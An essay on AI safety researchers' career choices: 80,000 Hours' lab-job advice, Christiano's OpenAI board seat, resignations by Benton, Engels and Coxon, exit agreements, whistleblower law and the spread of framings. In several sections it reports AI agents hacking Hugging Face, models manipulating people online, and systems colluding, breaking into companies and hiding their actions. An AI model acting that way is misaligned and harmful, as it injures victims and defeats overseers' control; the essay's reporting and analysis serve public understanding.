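In June 2023, 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* said that "many roles" had a high potential to reduce risk, and listed the chance to shape a lab's approach as an advantage. The August 2024 version says "some roles", no longer lists that advantage, and gives its recommendation as "it's complicated".

Events at OpenAI had made the organisation more concerned. It cites Altman's return, the safety team's resignations, and OpenAI's use of financial pressure to stop departing employees from criticising the company. The organisation also limited the OpenAI vacancies on its job board to information security and direct safety work.

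In September 2026, the guide was still the 2024 text with small changes. 80,000 Hours had added a link to Carlsmith's post and a note on OpenAI's legal effort to loosen the nonprofit's control of the business. 80,000 Hours advises readers to avoid work whose main effect is to make AI more powerful sooner. It believes this covers most jobs at a lab, including those in sales, communications and human resources. It makes an exception for people who trust a company's leaders enough to be enthusiastic about the company's success.

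Parts of this advice are out of date. The guide credits Anthropic's responsible scaling policy with prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones. It presents this as evidence that a responsible lab can lead the industry, but Anthropic has since removed the policy's unilateral commitments to pause.

The guide also relies heavily on career capital, meaning the skills, contacts and credentials that help someone do more good later. Ben Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, explained in The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever* (May 2026) why this matters less if powerful AI is near. A year of training that makes you 20% more productive takes four or five years to make up for the year of lost work. Todd still considers such training worthwhile because he thinks people should plan for the next five or ten years. For someone who expects the decisive events within three years, the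 immediate impact of a lab job matters more.

### Christiano's reasons for joining OpenAI's board

Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026 and also explained his decision on LessWrong, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*. Like Carlsmith, he was joining an organisation in an industry he thought was on course for an unacceptable risk. He wrote that OpenAI could significantly reduce the danger if it rose to the occasion, and that he wanted to help its safety committee oversee the company.

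Christiano places more hope than Karnofsky in what a single developer can do. He thinks labs have a lot of power to improve matters on their own, including by slowing down, and that this could help bring about agreements between companies and governments. Karnofsky expects that a lab slowing down would mainly please its rivals. But when asked at what point he would pause if he ran a lab, he said that in uncertain cases he would want to know whether a pause would create the political will for regulation or just make people laugh. The two could therefore support the same pause if they agreed on how the world would react.

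Christiano also depends less on the premise about worried employees, because his committee has formal powers. OpenAI confirmed in an agreement with California's attorney general, quoted by a commenter, that the committee can demand safeguards or halt a model's release even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. The Foundation owns about 26% of OpenAI's shares but appoints all of OpenAI's directors and can replace them at any time.

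Commenters saw several weaknesses in this. Most of the Foundation's board members, including Altman, also sit on the company's board. One commenter thought that most of the risk comes from training models and using them internally, before the committee has any release to halt. Another warned that the company could simply ignore its governance rules. The board that fired Altman in 2023 also had the formal power to do so, but he was soon reinstated.

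Christiano doesn't build models as a board member, so he helps the race mostly through his reputation for independence, which is useful to OpenAI whether or not he changes anything. He wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge the company by behaviour they can verify from outside. The OpenAI Foundation nevertheless presented his arrival as good news about its governance, which it believes is stronger for including people who challenge prevailing assumptions.

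The harshest reply to Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* came from someone who had also been affiliated with OpenAI. The critic argued that AI companies had captured the safety movement, so that people who should be holding the companies to account were serving the companies' interests. They said ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and themselves, to act with too little integrity. They also said that by joining the board, Christiano was committing himself not to discuss the companies honestly. The critic gave up their membership of Constellation, the Berkeley research centre, because they thought Christiano's outlook had shaped its strategy more than anyone else's.

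Another commenter preferred that some thoughtful people join powerful institutions and give up their public voice while others stay independent. The commenter thought Christiano had already given up his when he went to work for the government. His public warnings in November suggest he hasn't stopped talking about the danger, but criticising OpenAI by name while he helps to oversee it would be a harder test.

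## What people say when they leave, and what limits them

Researchers who resign from a lab can criticise it more freely than its employees or board members can, so journalists and officials often treat them as the best witnesses to what happens inside. Joe Benton, Josh Engels and Jacob Coxon left frontier labs within about three weeks in August and September 2026, then publicly explained why. The value of their accounts as evidence depends on what they saw, what they already believed when they joined, and what they were free to tell.

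### Benton's case for outside checks

In *一边警告AI失控一边继续训练*, written for the Chinese business news service Yicai, 刘 (2026) reports that Benton used to lead Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which studies how people can supervise AI systems smarter than they are. Benton had planned to write about his departure at some point. Coxon's resignation on 8 September made him want to say more, and he published his essay three days later.

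Benton argues that the companies already improve their models extremely fast and want to go faster by building AI that can improve itself. If this leads to superintelligence, he thinks, progress could become uncontrollable. Within a couple of years, people may share the world with agents smarter than any human, whose aims differ from their overseers' and whose abilities nobody can effectively constrain. He thinks humanity may not survive this, though he doesn't give a probability of his own.

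Benton blames competition more than any one company. He argues that every frontier lab underinvests in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. He points to the hundreds of OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and to Anthropic models that manipulated people on the internet. He says luck is part of the reason Anthropic hasn't had an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. As a former member of Anthropic's safety team, he is well placed to judge this, but he describes no near-misses that would let outsiders check his claim.

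He writes that many safety researchers at the companies want to do right by the world and feel trapped, because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

Benton would count it as a win if AI progress just stayed at today's pace. He is optimistic that engineers can build the technical means to enforce such a limit. He thinks political will is missing, along with legal protection, since companies that agreed to hold back together could face antitrust claims. He doubts that political will can form while only the companies can see what their best models do. A lab could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. Benton's example, as 刘 reports it, is that outsiders learned of the Hugging Face attack only because the agents had reached the public internet.

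This is why he chose METR. If an evaluator can show that independent checks are possible, he expects the companies' incentives to change. He also wants them to disclose how fast their models are improving, report near-misses as well as accidents, and let outsiders verify that their safety frameworks meet minimum standards.

METR can examine only what the companies let it. It can show that a check works but can't force a lab to accept one. Benton seems to recognise this, since he asks the public to demand transparency and says no organisation can do the job alone.

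His essay doesn't describe what he believed before he joined Anthropic, so it can't show whether the job made him more worried or whether he arrived with the same fears.

### Engels leaves DeepMind

Engels worked on Google DeepMind's AGI safety team. He had enjoyed the job and had turned down Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *谷歌研究员离职警告* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. He left in the second half of August because he thought the risks had grown too high, and about three weeks later he announced that he was joining METR. He warned that AI could cause "immense harm" within five years, as Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (2026) worded it.

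Engels's concern had grown after several recent incidents in which AI systems colluded with one another, broke into companies, hid what they were doing and manipulated people. He cared less about how bad each incident was than about the pattern, which suggested that increasingly independent systems were unreliable. Nobody yet knew how to make AI safe enough to improve itself. 刘 cautions that researchers often see such behaviour in tests they have designed to provoke it. This applies to some of the evidence, but the victim of the Hugging Face attack was a real company.

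At METR, Engels plans to study how misalignment arises in training, whether current safeguards are good enough, and whether the industry is on course to solve the problem. He says more time is needed.

刘 reports that Engels had long put the chance of losing control of AI above 20%. "Long" is vague, but it suggests that the summer's incidents strengthened a fear he already had. Before joining DeepMind, he was a doctoral student in Max Tegmark's research group, according to MATS's *Joshua Engels (Josh)*. Tegmark is one of the best-known campaigners for slowing AI down, so Engels must have met the argument early, though students don't always share their supervisor's opinions.

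### Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Many of the best-known people to leave labs with a warning had worked on safety, but Coxon had helped make the models more powerful. He spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns general abilities from huge amounts of data. In his resignation post, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the post had over 115 million views by the next day.

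In the TIME interview *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* (Booth, 2026), Coxon said he left because he had concluded that AI was speeding up and that nobody had it under control, not because of any single breakthrough. His main examples were AI's recent results in mathematics, which he had studied at Cambridge, and the Hugging Face attack, both public knowledge. Axios described him as one of several people warning that what they had seen up close could end humanity, which suggests secret evidence that he didn't claim to have.

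He also told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* similarly reports that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it was under, but didn't call it fake.

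He discussed his decision with many of his colleagues before he left, and most agreed that the industry's course was dangerous. He said they stayed out of a kind of fatalism. They had accepted that the race would happen and thought the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible.

Coxon found Anthropic's staff debated these risks openly. OpenAI was more guarded, partly because it leaked more, so even employees had trouble knowing what executives really thought. He also thought many more people at OpenAI were there for the money or hadn't considered the stakes.

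In his resignation post, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. Their private statements may not reflect their true views either, because people may sound more frightened than usual when they talk to a frightened colleague.

His account of OpenAI rests on much longer experience than his account of Anthropic. Axios reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months, while TechSpot says he arrived in July 2026, which would make it about two. Either way, he left before any of his Anthropic shares vested. This makes it hard to dismiss his warning as an attempt to raise Anthropic's value, since someone with that motive would have stayed until he owned the shares. He still has equity in OpenAI.

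Coxon knew the argument about extinction before he worked at a lab, though events during his time there made the danger seem closer. ChinaTechNews' *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026) reports that he came across Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school. It also quotes a former colleague who thought him a "normal researcher" with an ordinary awareness of the risks. Coxon told Booth that he definitely regretted his work, but that the world had looked very different three years earlier, and that it had taken him time to absorb emotionally that everything might go wrong.

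### Kokotajlo and Brundage

In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast of rapid AI progress. He joined OpenAI the following year and resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI. He then started the AI Futures Project, whose work Coxon cites as an inspiration.

Miles Brundage joined OpenAI in 2018 from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he had helped lead a report on how criminals and governments could misuse AI. He was OpenAI's senior adviser on AGI readiness when he left in October 2024. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, that the world wasn't ready either, and that he didn't expect OpenAI's leaders to disagree. He left partly because he wanted to publish more freely and be more independent. He later founded the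 AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit announced in January 2026 that promotes outside audits of frontier AI.

| Person | Evidence of earlier views | What seems to have changed by the time they left |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Forecast rapid AI progress before joining | Trust in OpenAI's conduct |
| Brundage | Wrote about the misuse of AI before joining | Willingness to work under a lab's constraints |
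| Benton | His essay gives none | Where he thinks safety work is most needed |
| Engels | Had long put loss of control above 20% | How urgent the danger seems |
| Coxon | Read *Superintelligence* at school | How close and real the danger seems |

None of the five is a clear case of someone who joined a lab unconcerned and became alarmed by secret information. They mostly changed their minds about timing, whether to trust their employer, or what to do next. These are also part of a person's view of AI risk, and working at a lab may well have affected them. But most of the five were already thinking about AI's dangers before they joined, so their departures are little evidence of whether lab work makes people more afraid.

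Departure statements are even weaker evidence of whether working at a lab makes people complacent. Someone whose fears fade after a year there has less reason to resign and is unlikely to publish an essay explaining why they stayed.

### Who gets heard

The missing testimony would matter less if the public heard from a fair sample of everyone who works at a lab. Suppose the labs employ 11,000 people, roughly Olson's total for four companies, and one in 2,000 quits with a public warning in a normal year. That gives five or six warnings a year, and the chance of at least one is above 99%. If something is badly wrong and the rate triples, the chance is still above 99%. News that an insider has quit in alarm is therefore about equally likely in both cases.

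The number of warnings is more informative. There were at least four in September 2026, including one from Bilal Chughtai, who also left DeepMind and said that AI progress might be outpacing alignment research (Kanchwala, 2026, *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*). In the example, the probability of four or more warnings in one month would be less than 1 in 700 at the ordinary rate and about 1 in 20 at the tripled rate.

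This calculation assumes that the four acted independently, which they probably didn't. Coxon prompted Benton to write in September, though he can't have caused Benton or Engels to leave, because both had left their jobs before he resigned. All three cited AI systems breaking into companies. The same few events could have led to several resignations, and if so, counting each one as separate evidence would exaggerate the danger.

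The public mood also affects how far a warning travels, so the reach of Coxon's post partly reflects what readers already felt. Fortune (2026) compares the post with earlier warnings. When the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave his warning on leaving Google in May 2023, there was no broad public backlash against AI. Opposition to data centres had barely begun when Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI a year later, and it became a majority view only in February and March 2026.

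A departing employee's warning can attract attention without giving much information. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, announced his departure in a letter that said "the world is in peril". CNN (2026) called the letter cryptic. Sharma wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, but he didn't explain why he was leaving or what Anthropic had done, if anything, to trouble him. Anthropic replied that he hadn't been its head of safety.

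People who never joined a lab get the least attention. Jan Kulveit imagined a more far-sighted Kokotajlo who turned down the job at OpenAI and whom hardly anyone noticed. Engels's case supports Kulveit's point. Engels turned down two frontier labs, which would rarely make the news and did so only because he was leaving a third. An ambitious researcher is more likely to be heard after joining a lab and quitting than after refusing to join, even if refusing was the wiser choice.

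Some who stay also speak out, as Hubinger and Samuel Marks did when they backed Coxon. Marks also wrote that many staff at AI developers "desperately want to slow down" and that more senior employees are generally more concerned (The Washington Times, 2026). Hundreds of lab employees had also signed the July statement on the pace of AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the statement urged Washington to back an international framework that could slow development.

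Marks's remark about seniority is useful because he stayed at a lab and was describing others who stayed. It counts against the idea that years at a lab, and the wealth that comes with them, reliably make people less worried. But senior staff may have joined early because they were already worried, and they may see more than junior staff do. Marks was also giving his impression of colleagues rather than survey results.

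The least worried people are largely absent from this debate. According to Fortune (2024), the researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun considered fears about AI overhyped and AGI decades away. A lab employee who agrees with them has no reason to quit in alarm. The same is true of the security experts in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026), who argue that the incidents on record call for tighter oversight, not panic. Benton also wants oversight, but he thinks far more depends on it.

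### Whether to resign in protest

The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Coxon wanted other staff to reconsider their work too (*Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*, 2026). Hubinger largely agrees with Coxon about the danger but has stayed at Anthropic, and believes the company is trying its best.

The case for resigning is strongest when other people can see what the person gives up. Coxon left a well-paid job two months before his shares would have vested, which shows more conviction than only saying that AI is dangerous. A resignation also deprives the company of skilled work, and it may unsettle colleagues who have stopped asking whether they should be there. If many of them stay because they are fatalistic, as Coxon says, seeing someone leave could influence them more than another argument would.

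Karnofsky makes the main objection to resigning, which is that if worried people leave, the staff who remain will care less about safety. Benton says this fear keeps many safety researchers in their jobs. 80,000 Hours also warns that resignations often change nothing and can backfire. A lone pretraining researcher is easier to replace than most people who read about him probably think.

Resigning combines at least two decisions, to stop helping the company and to speak out, though both sides tend to treat it as a single act. Hubinger and Marks spoke out and kept their jobs. Benton and Engels left for work that uses their knowledge of labs, so their moves make sense even if no company changes course as a result. For someone in pretraining like Coxon, stopping is part of the point, because the work makes models more powerful. A safety researcher who stops also gives up protective work, so the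 next job has to do more good to justify the move.

Employees who want to change a company's behaviour might do better to threaten to leave together. In 2023, such a threat by OpenAI's staff helped return Sam Altman to his post. Employees who make a threat also stay inside the company until they carry it out. But a threat works only if enough people want the same thing. OpenAI's staff were nearly united about Altman, and if Coxon is right about how few of them have thought seriously about the stakes, they are probably much less united about slowing down.

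### Exit agreements

Some former employees stay quiet because they signed agreements that require it. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to agree never to criticise the company or disclose that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity. Kokotajlo refused, and believed he was giving up about 85% of his family's net worth.

Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause should not have been in its documents. Within days the company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from the promise, except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other.

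The threat could have silenced people even if OpenAI never carried it out, because they couldn't know at the time whether it would. Silence from people who left OpenAI before May 2024 is therefore almost no evidence that they were content. Any increase in public criticism after that date might be due to the end of a contract rather than a change in opinion.

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in some past agreements, as Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged on LessWrong in July 2024. He regretted that some of these agreements had been unclear about whether signatories could disclose that they had signed them. He wrote that people were free to do so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against anyone raising safety concerns. This promise covers the most important subject, but a former employee might be unsure whether it also protects criticism of the company's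 lobbying or treatment of staff.

### What staff may publish

Current employees face different limits. Joe Carlsmith negotiated his before he joined Anthropic and has described them publicly, so they are easier to examine than most. He needs the company's approval to write publicly about his work there, such as the document that sets out how Claude should behave. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also informally tells Anthropic's communications staff what he plans to write about AI.

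Under these terms he could publish, without asking anyone's permission, an essay arguing that AI companies will probably lose control of their models. He would need Anthropic's approval to argue that the instructions it gives Claude were dangerously flawed. He therefore needs approval to write about the subject on which he has the most inside knowledge.

An ordinary reason for such a rule is that an employee who writes about his own project could reveal confidential plans or appear to speak for the company. But the rule limits what readers can infer. If Carlsmith writes often about the dangers of AI and seldom criticises the document he works on, he may be satisfied with it, or Anthropic may have turned down a draft.

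Carlsmith also expected informal pressure. He noted that working at a lab changes how readers receive a person's opinions, which can discourage that person from writing at all, and that lab staff are busy. He didn't consider it his duty to object publicly every time Anthropic did something he disagreed with. He also thought the company should choose carefully when to raise the alarm, because its warnings carry unusual weight. An employee who accepts that reasoning might hold back even if no rule requires it. Richard Ngo sees a wider habit of holding back, which he blames on the alignment community's fear of criticising powerful people. As a safeguard, Carlsmith would treat being unable to write as he wished as a strong reason to leave.

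Former staff remain bound by confidentiality, so they generally can't publish unreleased test results or details of how a lab trains its models, even if they are free to criticise it. This helps explain why resignation statements contain so much opinion and so little new evidence. When a former employee cites only public incidents, readers can't tell whether that person knows of nothing worse or isn't allowed to disclose what they know.

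### Legal protection for whistleblowers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the act. The largest developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report such concerns internally.

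The act protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, a description that would probably fit Benton's old job but not Coxon's. It covers reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to suitable people inside the company. It does not protect an employee who takes the same information to a newspaper or posts it on X.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill in May 2025 to extend whistleblower protections to more AI workers, including contractors, and to stop employers from making staff sign those protections away. The European Commission opened a confidential channel in November 2025 for reporting breaches of the EU's AI Act.

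Axios called Coxon a whistleblower, but he doesn't fit the usual legal meaning of the word. He objected to a race that the companies conduct openly, rather than reporting a broken law or a hidden incident, and said he hadn't seen Anthropic cut corners on safety. Whistleblower laws mainly protect people who know a particular fact that a company wants to hide, and they do much less for someone who objects to the company's declared aim.

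## How shared terms and assumptions spread

People who change employers bring with them their opinions about AI and their ways of talking about it. A *framing* is a shared term, assumption or way of posing a question that determines which answers seem reasonable. It differs from a belief, which can be wrong, and from a finding, which is a measured result.

Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* includes examples of both a belief and a finding. The belief was that human-level AI was about six years away, which Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, argued to its safety team in 2019. The finding, which OpenAI reported later, was that human raters preferred the answers of a small model trained on their feedback to those of a model more than 100 times larger.

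The term "overhang" frames how people discuss the pace of AI development. It means unused room for fast progress, such as the chips that would have piled up if OpenAI had scaled its models more slowly. To someone who thinks in these terms, building a stronger model today can look like a safety measure. Two people who disagree about the size of the overhang can both assume that development should speed up at some point and argue only about when.

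An idea that seems to have spread through a particular person may have spread anyway through papers or forums. The case for the person's influence is stronger if the idea was secret, if everyone had ignored it until they arrived, or if similar organisations that hired nobody like them were slower to take it up. The case is weak for chain-of-thought prompting, which means getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, because several people found the technique independently. According to Ngo, a researcher who writes as Janus knew about it more than a year before it became common, but didn't publicise it widely for fear of speeding up AI. A commenter who had urged the research group EleutherAI to keep quiet about it now doubts that this made any difference.

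### Channels that don't need a job change

In a 2024 article in the journal First Monday, Ahmed and co-authors described AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They studied four channels through which it recruits people and spreads its ideas: career advice and web forums, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

A student might join a university group, read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follow the forums, then take a job building language models and read safety papers from the same forums in the evenings. The student would have learned the community's framings before starting work, so someone surveying the lab's staff might credit the lab with ideas the student already had.

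Job moves aren't one of the four channels. Ahmed and co-authors point out that members of the community work throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organisations, which keeps their ideas in circulation. But people could be spread across those places without moving between them, and a description of a culture can't show whether anyone's views changed with their job. The study is more useful as a list of other explanations for shared language. For example, if a nonprofit and a lab both start using a new term, their staff may just have read the same forum post.

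### Open Philanthropy's four hypotheses

Open Philanthropy, a funder, paid for its own research programme on a set of questions. Its staff expanded the slogan that Carlsmith remembered, "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad", into long public reports.

Ajeya Cotra addressed "soon" in a 2020 draft. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a model that could transform the economy, using the human brain and evolution as guides, and when that much would become affordable. Her median date was around 2050. Tom Davidson addressed "big", asking whether AI could make the world economy grow many times faster than it does now, and "fast", asking how long it would take to get from AI that could do 20% of cognitive work to AI that could do all of it. Carlsmith addressed "bad". He split the danger into six claims, gave each a probability and multiplied them, which gave about a 5% chance of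 catastrophe by 2070.

In 2022, while both still worked at the funder, Cotra brought her median forward to about 2040 and Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. Carlsmith joined a lab about three years later, so working there can't have caused his change. Better models and other people's criticism are more likely explanations.

People adopted the questions more readily than the answers. A critic who thought Cotra's forecast of 2050 was far too late could argue for an earlier date by putting a smaller amount of computation into her method, but this meant accepting that computation was the right thing to estimate. Someone who thought progress depended on new ideas had a harder time joining the debate.

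Of the people behind the programme, Carlsmith and Karnofsky have since gone to Anthropic, and Davidson to Forethought, a research nonprofit. METR has also hired former staff of the funder, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, whose own main funder is Coefficient Giving. Experienced advocates of work on the same questions are now at a lab, an evaluator and a think tank.

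But anyone at those organisations could already have read the reports. Anthropic's founders also expected more computation to make AI more capable and worried about catastrophe before Carlsmith joined them. His arrival is therefore weak evidence that the movement of people spread the framing. The public reports, and grants to people who worked on the same questions, probably did more to spread it.

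### The responsible scaling policy

Under a responsible scaling policy, if tests show that a model could, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it goes further. In the strict version, a company without those safeguards has to stop.

ARC Evals, the group that became METR, developed the idea of a responsible scaling policy. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023 and credited ARC Evals with the idea. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies promised at a government summit in Seoul to publish similar policies.

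The idea could spread from a nonprofit to a lab without anyone changing jobs, because ARC Evals advised Anthropic from outside. Earlier jobs may have made this easier, since ARC's founder, Christiano, had worked with several of Anthropic's founders at OpenAI. Once the policy was published, anyone could copy it, and rivals and governments gave companies reasons to do so. Karnofsky was already promoting the same approach, as "if-then commitments", at the Carnegie Endowment in 2024, so he didn't pick it up by joining Anthropic the following year.

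The policies also shifted the usual question from whether companies should build more powerful AI to which test result should trigger which safeguard. A large part of the new question's appeal is that many people in labs and nonprofits could work on it together. It was less welcome to people who wanted the companies to stop without waiting for a test.

The companies later weakened their commitments but kept the shared vocabulary. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its promises to pause unilaterally, but it still has a document called a responsible scaling policy. Competition explains these changes better than the movement of staff does, because both companies weakened the part that would put them at the greatest disadvantage if their rivals carried on.

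### What came to count as alignment research

Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, argues in the most detail that people carried a framing between labs. The community had planned to make progress on alignment faster than on capabilities. In his account, alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did much to advance capabilities but kept calling the work alignment, until the term no longer distinguished alignment work from capabilities work.

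Ngo isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world. He objects that people ended up doing the opposite of what they set out to do, and that the community was too afraid of criticising powerful people to hold them to account. He calls this "pragmatic alignment", meaning that people accept almost any argument about good consequences and almost never call out the misuse of such arguments.

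Ngo's account begins with Christiano, who argued before joining OpenAI that human-level AI might come from methods much like existing ones. If so, researchers could start work on aligning it without waiting for a deeper theory of intelligence. Ngo thinks events have borne out Christiano's forecasts, including that progress would be more gradual than Yudkowsky expected. But he thinks Christiano made a strategic mistake by joining OpenAI. Christiano worked on the same projects there as people who had very different reasons for doing them, and outsiders took his good judgment as a point in favour of the whole company's strategy.

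The practical work also moved away from the theory. Christiano had proposed combining many copies of a model that imitates a person, so that together they could do harder tasks while remaining safe. But he and his colleagues mostly built reinforcement learning from human feedback. They applied it first to simple behaviours in toy environments and then to language models, which led to InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ngo thinks a far-sighted engineer who cared only about capabilities would have done much the same.

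A second project, WebGPT, followed the same pattern. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, persuaded several safety-minded researchers to work on it by arguing that a model that could look things up online would be more honest. ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, and a researcher from the team described it to Ngo as WebGPT without the web. Some people at OpenAI objected to the project, and one commenter remembers telling everyone involved that the honesty argument was poor.

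Ngo found no public criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from his time there, only an endorsement of its safety team. Ngo adds that he and most of his colleagues did no better. Yet Christiano told him that he hadn't supported the scaling up of GPT-2, and Ngo understands that he opposed it internally. When Christiano left, he also signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement, which included a promise not to criticise the company, as he confirmed in the comments on *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*. His public silence therefore reflected his situation as much as his views, and was not a reliable sign of approval.

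Christiano's silence mattered because so many people followed him. In the same discussion, someone who had worked on AI safety in the San Francisco Bay Area since 2016 recalled Yudkowsky and Christiano as the two main thought leaders. Another commenter said they often wonder what Christiano thinks of a new development, and have found no good substitute since he stopped posting regularly. When one person has this much influence, their choice of employer can change what thousands of others consider respectable. But people may also have followed Christiano because his forecasts were good, which is a legitimate reason to be persuaded.

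### Irving's move to DeepMind

Geoffrey Irving's move from OpenAI to DeepMind is the best evidence that a person carried an idea from one organisation to another, because DeepMind had the chance to adopt the idea before he arrived. Its leaders thought an AI system needed a real or simulated body to become generally intelligent. A small team was building a virtual world called Gaia, where agents would hunt and eat one another as animals did during evolution. DeepMind paid little attention to OpenAI's first two GPT models, and Ngo remembers almost nobody except Shane Legg sympathising with Leike's 2019 talk.

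Irving came to DeepMind knowing about OpenAI's unreleased models, and he rewrote a paper from his time at OpenAI, called "Language Is Enough", for his new colleagues. Demis Hassabis believed that language was of limited value to a system with no experience of the world. Irving replied that the people who wrote the training text had that experience, so a model could learn much of it from them. He then helped start DeepMind's first large language model, Gopher, and led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback. DeepMind presented Sparrow as alignment research, and Ngo considers it important for the later Gemini models.

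Leike's argument failed when he made it inside DeepMind, but the same argument succeeded when Irving arrived from OpenAI, a competitor, with private knowledge. His arrival may not fully explain the difference, because OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020, the year work on Gopher began, and DeepMind's researchers could see what a large language model did. DeepMind would probably have built some version of Gopher without Irving, so he may have sped up the work by months rather than changed the lab's direction.

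Results also changed minds without help from insiders. Hassabis had expected training on human feedback to fail because it seemed too easy, but he changed his mind when the team made it work. Ngo finds it suspicious that alignment researchers at all three labs built large language models and then added reinforcement learning, even though some had defended language models as a safer path than reinforcement learning. A simpler explanation is that the technique was very effective and everyone could see it.

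People also brought worries about AI to DeepMind. A commenter who joined its communications and policy staff in 2018 recalled that the company coached researchers to dismiss questions about existential risk as science-fiction alarmism and steer the conversation towards health and climate. Staff could acknowledge the risk more freely only after months of internal argument. The commenter says the arrival of Irving and other safety researchers helped, as did earlier work by Leike and others already there. Public opinion was changing at the same time, so this isn't proof either, but it is a first-hand account of newcomers helping to make a lab express more worry in public, the opposite of what people usually fear from movement.

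Anthropic's founders brought the framing with them. In their first paper, they described building a general-purpose assistant to study how to make it helpful, honest and harmless. They argued that earlier alignment researchers had lacked capable general systems to investigate, and that this excuse no longer held. Ngo finds it absurd to call building Claude's predecessor a direct attack on the alignment problem. But the founders' argument has some force, because it is hard to test a safety method for capable assistants without having one.

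### Corrections and replies

One of Ngo's charges was that Amodei was unwilling to hold back even the paper on scaling laws. Commenters replied that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months, and one had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it at all. Ngo retracted the charge, saying he had inferred Amodei's attitude from Amodei's position as the senior author.

Ngo also partly changed his mind about human feedback. Christiano had argued in an earlier retrospective that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations instead. Ngo answered with OpenAI's finding about the small model that beat one 100 times its size. Beth Barnes pointed out that this probably exaggerates the benefit, because OpenAI had trained the model to please the people who judged it. Ngo at first said this changed little, then accepted that it might shrink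 the effect a lot. After a reader showed that Yudkowsky had praised one of OpenAI's early papers on the method, Ngo became slightly more inclined to think the research had been a reasonable bet. Another reader added that Yudkowsky had mainly liked the paper's measurements of how the method broke down.

Irving had described his own doubts about safety work at labs when he explained why he joined the UK's AI Security Institute. He wrote that this work both improves safety and speeds up AI. He thought the arguments for doing it were often correct, but found them uncomfortable to live with from day to day. His position is closer to a regretful defence of the work than to the self-deception Ngo describes.

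In the fullest reply in the thread, Samuel Marks of Anthropic said he would have made the same choices in Christiano's place, and gave a scientific reason for starting with human feedback. Christiano and Irving wanted to study more elaborate methods, such as having two AI systems debate while a person judges. Unless researchers had first tried human labels alone, they couldn't tell whether a debate method's apparent success came from the debate or just from the labels.

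Marks agreed that he should stop following this policy if it made things worse, but he wanted the benefits counted too. He said that today's models mostly don't do the damage they could, write out much of their reasoning in readable language, and can help with research whose results are hard to score. He thought alignment work might deserve some of the credit. Ngo replied that such arguments are easy to distort because nobody can reliably calculate what would have happened otherwise.

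Ngo and Marks came closer to agreeing about overhangs. Ngo recalled Sam Altman arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would reduce an overhang of computing power. Ngo later learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the overhang. He took this as proof that Altman had been lying about his motives. Marks also thinks the overhang arguments look half-baked in hindsight. Another commenter defended them, arguing that slower progress later would give people more months to study nearly dangerous systems. The critics' reply that early progress also brings more chips applies here too.

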